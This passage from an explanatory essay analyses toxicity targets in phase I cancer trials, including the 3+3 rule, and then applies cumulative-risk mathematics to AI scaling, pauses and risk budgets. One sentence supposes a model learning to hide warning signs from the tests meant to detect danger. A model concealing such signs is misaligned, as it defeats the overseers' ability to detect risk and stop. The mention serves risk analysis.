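The chance of benefit differs at least as much between groups of patients. In *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients*, a 2025 review of children in phase I trials, 25 percent of the 242 treated enrolments led to a response. Among children in their first such trial, the rate was 54 percent for blood cancers and 19 percent for solid tumours. In the glioma trial it was about 9 percent, but the disease stayed stable or improved in 85 percent of patients, which may matter more for a slow-growing tumour near the optic nerve. Given these differences, an exchange-rate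 argument would produce different targets for different patients, but the targets in actual protocols vary much less than that.

Some specialists have moved to lower figures. According to Frankel and colleagues, tutorials from the 2000s already suggested 10 to 20 percent for treatments taken over many cycles. They also report that Beat Neuenschwander, the first author of the 2008 paper behind the Bayesian model that many recent trials use, now prefers a range of acceptable toxicity such as 0 to 15 percent, depending on the clinical setting. Frankel and colleagues ask whether doctors who aim for 25 percent need the lower limit of the 16 to 33 percent range, or could treat every dose with a toxicity rate between 0 and 33 percent as permissible. Investigators would then choose among the tolerable doses on other grounds, such as the drug's biological effect or the number of cycles patients complete.

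The US Food and Drug Administration is pushing in the same direction. Its Project Optimus questions the assumption that the MTD offers the best balance between toxicity and benefit, which makes the choice of target rate less important. The convention has changed less, and *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, published in October 2025, still gives the customary target as about 30 percent.

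## The target implied by the 3+3 rule

Most phase I cancer trials choose their doses by a rule that contains no target rate. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, found the 3+3 rule in 161 of 218 dose-escalation trials (74 percent) published from 2020 to 2022. Only 14 used the CRM, which needs a stated target, or a variant of it. A 3+3 trial still ends at a dose with some DLT rate, so statisticians have tried to work out the rule's implicit target, the DLT rate at which it tends to stop. Their estimates range from about 17 to 29 percent. Much of that spread is real, because the rate depends on the drug and the dose levels as well as the rule.

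### The rule and its variants

Investigators treat three patients at the lowest dose level and count DLTs. Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, set out what happens next:

| DLTs at the current level | Next step |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 patients | Go up one level |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more patients at the same level |
| 2 or 3 of 3 | Close this level as too toxic and go down |
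| 1 of 6 | Go up one level |
| 2 or more of 6 | Close this level as too toxic and go down |

A closed level stays closed for the rest of the trial. After going down, the investigators treat three more patients at the lower dose if only three have already received it. If two or more of the six have DLTs, they go down again. The trial ends when a level has had at most one DLT in six patients and the level above it has had at least two DLTs. The lower level is the MTD.

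Many trials use a shorter version. As Wheeler and colleagues describe it, the investigators stop as soon as a level fails and take the level below as the MTD, even if only three patients have received it. Burnett and colleagues mention a more tolerant version, in which a trial stops after DLTs in more than two of six patients. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* lists variants with other group sizes, such as 2+4, 3+3+3 and 3+1+1, also called "best of five". Investigators can also begin with one patient per level and switch to groups of three after the first DLT. If the lowest level fails, some investigators close the trial and others try a fraction of the starting dose.

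None of these versions refers to a quantity that the trial is meant to estimate. A CRM trial estimates the dose that matches its target, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Hather and Mackey point out that the 3+3 rule produces an estimate without defining what it estimates. The MTD is the dose on which the procedure ends, so by that definition it can't be too high or too low.

### The chance of moving up

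Suppose that every patient at some level has the same probability p of a DLT, independently of the others. The investigators can move up from that level in two ways. All three patients in the first group may escape a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³. Or exactly one of them has a DLT, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and then all three in the second group escape, with probability (1 − p)³. Adding the two gives

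P(moving up) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| DLT probability at the level (p) | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Under the 3+3 rule, the chance of escalating falls slowly as the rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) rises. Investigators move up from a dose that causes DLTs in 40 percent of patients nearly a third of the time, and they stop at a dose with a 10 percent rate about once in eleven times. With only three or six patients at each dose, they can't distinguish these rates much more reliably.

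The 3+3 rule is as likely to escalate as to stop at a dose with a DLT rate of just under 30 percent. That rate depends on the details of the rule. If investigators treated three more patients after either one or two DLTs in the first three, and stopped only at a third DLT, it would be about 43 percent.

Thirty percent is not the 3+3 rule's target, even though a dose with that toxicity rate is about equally likely to pass or fail. Storer's two-in-a-row rule does settle where moving up and moving down are equally likely, but a trial under that rule keeps moving and can correct an early step down by going up again. A 3+3 trial never reopens a level that has failed, and it recommends a dose below that level. It also reaches a toxic level only if it has passed every level beneath.

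That last condition matters most when there are many levels. If a trial has eight levels, each with a DLT rate of only 10 percent, the chance of passing all eight is 0.906 to the eighth power, or 45 percent. The trial therefore stops at one of them 55 percent of the time, even though all eight doses are too low for an investigator who wants a 25 percent rate. If the rate were 5 percent at each level, the trial would still stop early about 19 percent of the time.

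More realistically, suppose the DLT rate rises by a fixed number of percentage points with each level, starting from zero just below the first level, and the investigators use the shorter version of the rule. The formula gives the chance of ending at each dose. We can use these chances to calculate the average DLT rate at the selected dose, excluding trials that fail at the first level.

| Rise in DLT rate per level | Average DLT rate at the selected dose |
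|---|---|
| 20 points | 27% |
| 10 points | 22% |
| 5 points | 19% |
| 2.5 points | 16% |

Every row uses the same drug and the same rule, so the 11-point difference in the implicit target comes only from the spacing of the doses. Investigators who add intermediate doses out of caution therefore also lower the target, probably without meaning to.

Adding dose levels changes which dose the 3+3 rule picks only if the extra levels carry some risk. In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (2016), Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues simulated trials of a drug with a DLT rate of 20 percent at the third level. The rule picked that level in 68 percent of trials. When they added three lower starting levels with DLT rates far below 1 percent, it still picked the same dose in 68 percent of trials. But the median trial grew from 12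 to 21 patients, and the share treated below the right dose rose from 50 to 71 percent.

Real trials mostly have few dose levels. In the review by Li and colleagues, half of the dose-escalation trials had two or three levels, and about a fifth had five or six. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier review of 197 trials with a median of five levels and a range from 2 to 12. Trials with so few levels often run out of doses before the rule stops them. Across all designs, 48 percent of the trials in Li and colleagues' review never reached an MTD. When that happens in a 3+3 trial, the DLT rate at the highest dose tested depends more on which doses the investigators chose to test than on any implicit target.

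### Why the published estimates differ

Hather and Mackey collect three earlier estimates of the toxicity rate implied by the 3+3 rule. They attribute a range of 23 to 28 percent, based on 22 actual trials, to Smith and colleagues (1996). Lin and Shih (2001) got 19 to 29 percent from three quite different curves relating dose to toxicity. Storer (2001), who had proposed 33 percent in an earlier paper, considered the rule appropriate for finding a dose with a rate of 20 to 25 percent.

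Lin and Shih found a range because they applied the same rule to different drugs, which moved the implicit target by 10 percentage points. Hather and Mackey similarly note that the rule might give an unbiased estimate of the 20 percent dose for one drug and of the 30 percent dose for another.

The figure from actual trials is harder to interpret. *Design and results of phase I cancer clinical trials* (Smith, Lee and colleagues, 1996) covers 23 trials at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, all using the standard method of treating groups of patients at rising doses. For the trials in which bone marrow damage limited the dose, the abstract estimates the probability of serious marrow damage at the recommended dose at between 23 and 66 percent. Hather and Mackey may have meant a different quantity, since this range covers one kind of toxicity in a subset of the trials. But its upper end is so much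 higher that 23 to 28 percent is a poor summary of how toxic the recommended doses were.

The target also depends slightly on the version of the rule, since allowing a return to lower dose levels reduces it by a percentage point or two. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues multiplied the true DLT rate at each dose by the chance that the trial would select it, added up the results, and averaged over three curves. They got about 17 percent for the full rule, which includes the return to lower levels. Applying the formula for moving up to the same three curves gives 16, 20 and 20 percent for the shorter version, an average of about 19. The ranges they quote from earlier work for the shorter version are 17 to 26 and 20 to 25 percent, but the rest of the gap between those and the full rule's 17 percent comes from comparing different drugs.

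Single trials also vary considerably around the average. On the flattest curve, the DLT rate rises from 9 to 20 to 34 percent over three neighbouring dose levels, and the implicit target is 20 percent. The shorter rule selected the 20 percent dose in only 37 percent of trials, a lower dose in 35 percent and a higher one in 28 percent.

### A range of targets that give the same answer

Many investigators believe that the 3+3 rule finds a dose with a DLT rate between one in six and two in six. Hather and Mackey use isotonic regression, a standard statistical method, to show in what sense this is true.

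The method starts from the observed DLT rate at each level and assumes only that the true rate never falls as the dose rises. If the observed rates already rise in order, it leaves them alone. If they don't, it finds the closest sequence that does, giving more weight to levels with more patients. In practice this means pooling neighbouring levels that are out of order. Suppose a trial ends with these results:

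| Level | DLTs | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Level 2 looks more toxic than level 3, which contradicts the assumption, so the method combines them into one DLT among twelve patients.

Suppose an investigator sets a target and selects the highest dose whose fitted rate doesn't exceed it. With a target of 20, 25 or 30 percent, the choice here is level 3, which is also the MTD under the 3+3 rule. Hather and Mackey prove that the two agree for any target from 1/6 up to, but not including, 1/3. The stopping rule ensures that when a 3+3 trial ends, every level up to the MTD has an observed rate of at most 1/6, and every level tested above it has a rate of at least 1/3. Pooling levels on the same side of this gap can't move a fitted rate into or across it, so every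 target in that range selects the same dose.

The range excludes 1/3 because a target of exactly 1/3 would permit a dose at which two of six patients had DLTs, which the 3+3 rule rejects. It includes 1/6 because the rule accepts a dose at which one of six patients had a DLT, and a target just below 1/6 would reject that dose.

So two investigators, one hoping for a toxicity rate of 17 percent and the other for 32, could run the same 3+3 trial and both regard the dose chosen as the one they wanted, and the data would not contradict either of them. But the rule uses observed rates in groups of three or six, and the true rate at the MTD may lie outside the range of those rates, as it often did in the simulations above.

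Hather and Mackey also matched the rule to a Bayesian design by Ji, Li and Bekele, which requires a stated target. With groups of three, a target of 17 percent and suitable settings for the other parameters, that design produces exactly the same table of moves as the 3+3 rule. To make the trials identical, Hather and Mackey also had to change the design's stopping rule. They describe the match as an example. It depends on the other settings, and a range of nearby targets works as well, so it is limited evidence that 17 percent is the true target, even though that figure is close to the average that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found.

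### The worst case

A cautious investigator may care less about the average than about the chance of selecting a dose that is much too toxic. For a DLT rate v that the investigator considers unacceptable, Hather and Mackey calculate r(v), the highest probability, across all possible drugs, that the full 3+3 rule selects a dose with a DLT rate of v or more.

The worst drug for this purpose has no toxicity at all below some level, so that the trial is certain to get that far, and a rate of exactly v at that level and every level above it. Call the first of these toxic levels the danger level. The trial ends safely only if the danger level fails. Three probabilities determine how likely that is, each for a level with rate v:

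- a = (1 − v)³ is the chance of no DLT among three patients.
- b = 3v²(1 − v) + v³ is the chance of two or more DLTs among three patients.
- f = 3v(1 − v)²[1 − (1 − v)³] + b is the chance that a level fails on the way up, which is 1 minus the chance of moving up.

The danger level may fail at once, with probability f. Otherwise, it may pass with no DLTs in three patients (a), the next level may fail (f), and the three extra patients treated at the danger level on the way back may include two or more with DLTs (b). That route has probability a × f × b. The trial may also climb two levels beyond the danger level before coming back through both, or three, and each further level multiplies the probability by another a × b. Adding up all these routes gives f/(1 − ab), and so

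r(v) = 1 − f/(1 − ab)

For v = 25 percent, a is 0.422, b is 0.156 and f is 0.400, so r is 0.57. A 3+3 trial can therefore have up to a 57 percent chance of selecting a dose that causes DLTs in at least 25 percent of patients. The same formula gives a maximum of 45 percent for a DLT rate of 30 percent or more, 25 percent for a rate of 40 percent or more, and 12 percent for a rate of 50 percent or more.

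In the shorter version, the trial never returns to the danger level, so the worst case is the chance of moving up from it, which is 60 percent at a toxicity rate of 25 percent. Treating three more patients on the way back down reduces the worst case by only three percentage points.

These are upper limits, and an actual drug will usually fall below them, because most drugs cause some toxicity at lower doses, which gives the trial more chances to stop. The figure of 57 percent should mainly concern someone who chose the 3+3 rule believing it keeps the rate below 25 percent. In the worst case for v = 25 percent, the dose in question has a rate of exactly 25 percent, which an investigator with a 25 percent target would consider a success.

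The worst case depends on the group sizes. If investigators treat one patient per level until the first DLT and then treat groups of three, the limit for a 25 percent rate rises from 57 to 74 percent. Groups of four give the lowest limits of the designs Hather and Mackey compared. But a trial with groups of four has at least a 30 percent chance of ending on a dose with a DLT rate below 15 percent, even where higher doses would be acceptable. A dose that low may be too weak to work.

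### The fimepinostat trial

The drug fimepinostat blocks two kinds of enzyme involved in several childhood cancers. Shulman, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *A Phase 1 Trial of Fimepinostat in Children and Adolescents*, tested it with a 3+3 design in young people whose tumours had come back or resisted treatment. None of the three patients given 27.5 milligrams per square metre of body surface had a DLT, and neither did any of the three given 35. One of the six given 45, the highest planned dose, had a DLT. The investigators therefore recommended 45 for the next stage of the trial, where they planned to treat more patients and look for signs of benefit.

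The first three patients in that stage all had DLTs. That brought the total at 45 milligrams to four of nine patients, or 44 percent, and the investigators lowered the recommended dose to 35 milligrams.

The investigators had applied the rule correctly. If the true DLT rate at 45 milligrams was 44 percent, the formula gives a 24 percent chance that the level would pass. If the true rate was 20 percent, a pass was likely (71 percent), but the chance of three DLTs in the next three patients was less than 1 percent. It therefore seems more plausible that the rate was high and the first group was lucky than that the rate was low and the second group was unlucky. Alternatively, the rate may have changed, because the investigators restricted the later stage to cancers driven by a particular family of genes, and those patients may have tolerated the drug less well.

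There was even less evidence for the lower dose. Seven more patients received 35 milligrams, but only two could be assessed for DLTs, mainly because the others' cancers progressed too soon. One of the two had a DLT. Including the three earlier patients, one in five had a DLT, or 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 72 percent. Shulman and colleagues acknowledge that there should have been at least six assessable patients. If a sixth had had a DLT, the 3+3 rule would have ruled out that dose too.

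For the later stage, the investigators had decided in advance to hold a formal safety review if two of six or three of nine patients had DLTs, which is a rate of one third in both cases. They now had to judge whether a given dose was acceptable instead of choosing the next level, so they needed a limit on the DLT rate and adopted one, which the 3+3 rule had never required them to state.

### What investigators gain and lose without a stated target

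The 3+3 rule's obvious advantage is simplicity. A doctor can apply it from a card, without software or a statistician, and can explain it to a colleague in a minute. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suspect that this may be the only reason such rules are still used in most phase I trials. Investigators also don't have to assume a particular dose-toxicity curve. Hather and Mackey add that many investigators prefer to fix only the first dose and decide on later ones as side effects appear, because animal studies can be a poor guide to toxicity in people. The 3+3 rule allows this, but most simulations that compare it with newer designs assume that all the dose levels are fixed beforehand.

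Trials under the rule are also small. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* compares several designs by simulation. The 3+3 rule had the fewest patients and the fewest DLTs in four of five scenarios. It was also the least likely to select the right dose. These findings are connected because a trial that stops early harms fewer patients but also provides less information about which dose is right.

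A less creditable attraction of the 3+3 rule is that nobody has to defend a number. If an investigator writes "25 percent" into a protocol, an ethics committee may ask why a quarter of patients should have severe side effects, and the literature on explicit targets shows that there may be no good answer. Under the 3+3 rule the question need not come up, although the patients face much the same risk. People who write AI safety rules without stating a probability likewise avoid having to justify one.

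The 3+3 rule is usually criticized as inaccurate. *Target toxicity design for phase I dose finding* (2021) cites simulations in which the rule identifies the MTD in as few as 30 percent of trials. Such figures need care because the rule has no target, so whoever runs the simulation must choose one to define the correct dose. A simulation that sets the target at 33 percent will make the rule look worse than one that sets it at 20 percent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues chose 20 percent to be fair to the rule. On their three dose-toxicity curves, the shorter version of the rule found the right dose in 68, 49 and 37 percent of trials, and the CRM found it in 76, 74 and 54 percent. The CRM trials were larger, with up to 21 or 24 patients against a median of 12 to 15, which may account for part of the CRM's advantage. The rest is presumably because the CRM uses results from every dose level, while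 the 3+3 rule uses only those from the current one.

More seriously, investigators lose control over how much toxicity to accept. Hather and Mackey observe that someone with metastatic pancreatic cancer may be willing to risk more toxicity than someone with newly diagnosed late-stage prostate cancer. Investigators who state a target can set it higher for the first patient and lower for the second. The 3+3 rule applies the same procedure to both, and the resulting toxicity rate depends on how the doses are spaced. Wheeler and colleagues warn that the true risk at the resulting MTD is often far from what the clinicians would consider acceptable. The clinicians may not notice, because they never specified what risk they would accept.

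## How risk adds up over many steps

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) affects one patient and the trial carries on with the others, so clinicians who misjudge one dose can correct the mistake at the next. The expected harm over a whole trial is therefore the number of patients at each dose level multiplied by the DLT rate at that level, summed over all levels. If investigators treat three patients at a rate of 5 percent, three at 10 percent, six at 20 percent and six at 30 percent, they should expect 0.15 + 0.3 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.45 DLTs among 18 patients.

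A catastrophe that ends the series is different. If a new AI model causes one at the third step, nobody takes the fourth. The event can happen at most once, so what matters is the probability that it happens at all. Write p₁ for the per-step risk of the first step, p₂ for that of the second, and so on. Getting through the series means getting through every step, so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

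Twenty steps at 1 percent risk each give a cumulative risk of 18 percent. A developer who mistook the 25 percent target of a cancer trial for a per-step risk would reach a cumulative risk of 76 percent after five steps. In the trial, the toxicity rate stays at 25 percent however many patients the doctors treat.

The formula can also be solved for the risk per step. If a regulator sets a cumulative risk budget B and divides it equally among n steps, each step may carry a risk of 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n), which is almost exactly B/n when B is small. A budget of 1 percent over 20 steps allows about 0.05 percent per step, or one chance in 2,000.

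### Budgets for a series with no known end

Dividing the total acceptable risk by the number of steps requires knowing that number, and nobody knows how many more times AI developers will scale up. If the risk per step stays constant and above zero, the cumulative risk approaches 100 percent as the steps continue. At 1 percent per step, it passes 50 percent at step 69 and 90 percent at step 230. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) likewise state that, in continuous time, humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe for good only if the hazard rate, added up over the whole future, is finite.

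In an open-ended series, the risk allowed at each step therefore has to shrink. The regulator could give the first step half the budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. With a budget of 1 percent, the first three allowances are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percent, and the sum of all the allowances stays below 1 percent however long the series runs. The cumulative risk can't exceed the sum of the per-step risks, so it stays below 1 percent too.

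Halving the allowance at each step soon makes it tiny. The tenth step gets about one chance in 100,000. A schedule that shrinks more slowly gives step k a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, or a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on. These fractions also add up to 1, and the tenth step gets one chance in 11,000. Allowances that shrink even more slowly may not have a finite sum. If they fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the event is again certain to happen eventually, although a developer who started at 1 percent would need something like 10³⁰ steps to reach a cumulative risk of 50 percent.

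Both schedules are awkward for AI because they require the most safety at the latest steps, when the models are most capable and probably most dangerous. A regulator who knew where the series ended could instead save most of the risk budget for those steps.

Statisticians solved a similar problem for large trials that compare two treatments. A monitoring committee looks at the results several times and can stop the trial early if one treatment seems clearly better. Each look is another chance to declare a difference that isn't there, and the first such mistake ends the trial. Statisticians keep the total probability of this mistake across all looks at a fixed level, usually 5 percent. With a single look at the end, they require a test statistic of at least 1.96. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, compare two ways of dividing the 5 percent over five looks. Pocock's method requires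 2.41 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires about 4.6 at the first look and only 2.04 at the last, so it uses very little of the 5 percent early on.

Both methods assumed that the committee had fixed the number of looks and spaced them evenly. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, with 3,837 patients, the committee met when scheduling allowed, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. It stopped the trial after the sixth of seven planned looks, and critics pointed out that the assumptions hadn't held. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, proposed fixing the rate of spending instead. Their spending function sets how much of the 5 percent the committee may have used by the time it has gathered a given fraction of the planned information, such as half the expected deaths. The function starts at zero and reaches the full 5 percent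 when the information is complete. At the halfway point, the committee may have used 3.1 percentage points under a Pocock-type function and 0.6 under an O'Brien–Fleming-type function. The committee can add or move looks without changing the total.

A regulator could copy this by tying the risk budget to capability gained instead of the number of models released. A developer would then be allowed to use a set share of the budget by the time it was halfway to a stated capability, whether it got there with two models or ten. But a spending function needs an endpoint, and AI scaling, unlike a trial, may not have one. A trial statistician can also use the mathematics of random sampling to set the error probability at each look. A developer has to estimate the risk it is taking, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

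### A dangerous threshold in an unknown place

Tying the budget to capability also closes a loophole. Suppose a catastrophe happens as soon as capability passes a fixed but unknown threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 10 units. A developer that advances 5 units in one step has a 50 percent chance of passing it.

Now suppose the developer takes five steps of one unit each. The first has a risk of 1/10. If nothing happens, the threshold must lie in the remaining 9 units, so the second step has a risk of 1/9, and the next three have risks of 1/8, 1/7 and 1/6. The chance of getting through all five is

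9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/10

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the cumulative risk is again 50 percent. With fifty steps of a tenth of a unit, the risk per step rises from 1 percent to just under 2 percent, and the total is still 50 percent. The terms cancel in the same way for any other distribution of the threshold, so the cumulative risk depends only on how far the developer goes.

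In this example, a regulator who capped the risk per step at 2 percent without fixing the size of a step would therefore not limit the total risk. The developer could comply by releasing fifty slightly better models instead of one much better one. The developer's clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because each successful step in this example makes the next step of the same size more dangerous.

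Small steps do help if they give the developer a warning and a chance to stop. Suppose every model within one unit below the threshold shows a warning sign. The developer tests for it before each step and stops permanently if the test is positive. The test detects the sign 90 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm.

| Length of each step | Number of steps | Cumulative risk without the test | Cumulative risk with the test |
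|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2.5 units | 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 1 unit | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 units | 10 | 50% | 1% to 5% |

With a single leap, the test helps only if the threshold lies in the first unit. With steps of one unit, the developer always tests a model in the warning zone before passing the threshold, so the risk falls to a tenth of 50 percent, or 5 percent. With half-unit steps, the developer nearly always gets two chances to notice the warning sign. If the two tests fail independently, the risk is about 1 percent. If they fail for the same reason, for instance because the model has learned to hide the sign, the risk stays at 5 percent.

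The risk falls only because the developer stops when it detects a warning sign. With one-unit steps, it abandons the series in 45 percent of cases, and if it ignored the warnings, its risk would return to 50 percent. The steps also have to be short compared with the warning zone. If the sign appeared only half a unit below the threshold, one-unit steps would leave a risk of 27.5 percent, because for half of the possible thresholds no step would land in the warning zone. The 90 percent detection rate is invented, and evidence is needed to establish how well real tests detect danger in advance.

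### Risks with a common cause

The formula for cumulative risk works even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each p is conditional on all earlier steps having gone well. People often use other values, such as today's estimate for every future step.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the developer's main safety method has a flaw, in which case each of 20 steps carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Without the flaw, the steps carry no risk. Each step then looks like a 1 percent risk today, but the cumulative risk is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 8.8 percent, less than half of the 18 percent for independent steps. The total is lower because the risk is concentrated in the cases where the method is flawed. In those cases, more than one of the steps would probably have caused the catastrophe, but since it can happen only once, the others add nothing to the total.

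Under these assumptions, each successful step also gives the developer evidence that there is no flaw. After 20 successful steps, the probability of a flaw has fallen from 10 percent to 1.3 percent, and the risk of the next step is 0.13 percent. This inference fails if the flaw causes harm only in very capable models. Suppose the flaw is harmless for the first 15 steps and then causes a 40 percent risk at each of the last five. The first 15 successes provide no evidence about the flaw, since they would have happened with or without it, so the sixteenth step has a risk of 4 percent even though every earlier step succeeded. The cumulative risk over all 20 steps is 9.2 percent.

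Statisticians have worked out the effect of such dependence exactly for sequential trials. A test statistic of 2.41 corresponds to a false-positive probability of about 1.6 percent at a single look, and five independent looks would give a total of 7.7 percent. The total in Pocock's design is only 5 percent, because each look includes the data from all the earlier ones.

When failures share a cause, the chance that at least one step goes wrong can be lower than if the failures were independent. But a shared cause can also raise the chance that all the protections against the same danger, such as testing and safeguards, fail at once.

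Uncertainty about the size of the risk also acts as a common cause, and a single best guess can hide that uncertainty. Suppose a developer thinks the per-step risk is most likely 0.1 percent, but allows a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. If the developer used only its best guess, it would report a cumulative risk of about 2 percent over 20 steps. Averaging over both possibilities gives nearly 11 percent.

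### Step hazard and state hazard

The risks discussed so far come only from training more capable models, but a developer that has stopped can still be in danger from the model it already runs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes step hazard from state hazard. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model before anyone understands how it will behave, so it grows with every unit of capability gained. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use, so it grows with every month of use.

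The distinction between state risks and step risks goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk, since waiting longer means more chances of being hit, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step risk. Delaying that step gives people more time to make it safe, but they remain exposed to asteroids and other state risks in the meantime.

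Gan combines both hazards in one formula. F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard λ, which is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe arrives if it hasn't happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the state hazard at capability F, and the second is the step hazard. Safety knowledge scales both down equally, and Gan measures it so that adding 0.69 to S halves them. Adding up λ over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

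P = 1 − e^(−H)

This is the earlier formula applied to a large number of very small steps. A risk of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. P never exceeds 1, even when H does.

To isolate the effect of speed, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) leaves out safety knowledge and adds up the hazard by capability level instead of by month. The state part is then h(F) times the months spent at each level, summed over the levels. The step part is the sum of k(F) over the levels, so it doesn't depend on speed, as with the threshold in an unknown place. If safety knowledge never improves, developers who slow down but pass through the same levels increase the state part and leave the step part unchanged.

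Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress never raises the long-run risk and usually lowers it, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. In that case, a permanent halt at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain. If danger comes from the steps instead, a complete halt is safest. But if technology keeps advancing, faster progress may raise the risk, lower it or, in what they call the "Russian roulette" case, make no difference. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is above zero.

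Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed assumes that protective technologies speed up along with the dangerous ones, and they use an example to show what can happen when they don't. In the example, protection improves only with time, so the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster than that, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so acceleration can remove the chance of survival. Whether slowing AI down is wise therefore depends on how much safety work people can do in the time gained and how dangerous the existing models are in the meantime.

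### When a pause helps

In Gan's formula, a pause in capability sets dF/dt to zero, so there is no step hazard during the pause. The state hazard continues because the latest model is still in use, but it falls as safety researchers add to S. When developers start again, they take the remaining steps with more knowledge.

Gan's inputs to the model are illustrative. At full speed, the AI frontier takes 18 months to go from systems that fully automate software engineering (F = 0) to systems that outdo top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (F = 1), with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe on the way. Strict risk assessment cuts that probability to 40 percent. Gan takes these numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers them "for the sake of example". Other estimates of the risk are far lower. Gan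 also assumes that, at full speed, half the hazard is state hazard, and that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which the frontier crosses in the last three months.

Gan took a risk of 40 percent as given, assumed that a 12-month pause at the very start would achieve it, and worked out how productive safety research must then be. Each month of research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At that rate, a year of research cuts the hazard still ahead from 1.386 to 0.493. The first models are not very dangerous, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. Because the calculation assumes this result, it is not evidence that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

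The model is more useful for showing when a pause does harm. Let h be the state hazard when the pause begins, after allowing for the safety knowledge already gained. Let R be the cumulative hazard still ahead without a pause, and σ the amount that researchers add to S each month (0.086 in Gan's scenario). Rearranging Gan's equation for a pause of L months, after which development resumes along its original path, gives a remaining cumulative hazard of

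h/σ + (R − h/σ) · e^(−σL)

This risk equals R with no pause and moves towards h/σ as the pause gets longer. A pause of any length therefore lowers the risk if h is less than σR and raises it if h is more than σR. So a pause helps only if another month with the current model adds less danger than a month of research removes from the future.

| Capability when the pause begins | Risk still ahead without a pause | Risk still ahead with a 12-month pause |
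|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 95% |

The lower two rows come from applying the formula to Gan's scenario. Once capability reaches just under 0.6, about two months before the end of the full-speed path, using the current model for a year becomes more dangerous than scaling to the end. By 0.9, a year of use is much more dangerous than finishing.

The AI Futures Project gives the opposite advice, which is to slow down late, when hurrying is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with safety research. That would require research to become much more productive than Gan assumes. For a pause at 0.9 to break even in this scenario, each month of research would have to remove about 70 percent of later hazard instead of 8 percent.

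Slowing down also means different things in the scenario and in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Developers in the scenario stop improving the model but keep using it, whereas the AI Futures Project wants developers who catch a model misbehaving to withdraw it until they have good protections. Withdrawing the model would remove most of the state hazard and make a late pause look much better. The bad result at 0.9 is mainly an argument against halting improvements while continuing to use a dangerous model.

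The productivity of safety research is also a common cause in the earlier sense, since it affects the hazard at every later step. Gan varies it while keeping the other assumptions fixed. With a 12-month pause at the start, the probability of catastrophe is 60 percent if research is a quarter less productive than in the main scenario, and 6 percent if it is twice as productive. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity, so a developer can't tell beforehand how much risk would remain after a pause.

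Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe safety as a line that rises at a steady speed. There is no danger while the most capable model is below the line, and above it the hazard grows with the distance. In an invented example, the best model is 4 units above the line, the line rises by half a unit a month, and the hazard is 1 percent a month for each unit of distance. If development stops, safety catches up in eight months, and the probability of catastrophe during the pause is 15 percent. If development continues at one unit a month, the probability over the same eight months is 38 percent, and the gap doubles to 8 units. Once safety has caught up, developers can advance at its pace without any risk, so after a temporary pause the accumulated hazard stays finite even over an endless series of steps. This result depends on safety continuing to improve on its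 own during the pause, which Fudenberg and Koh assume.

### Several developers

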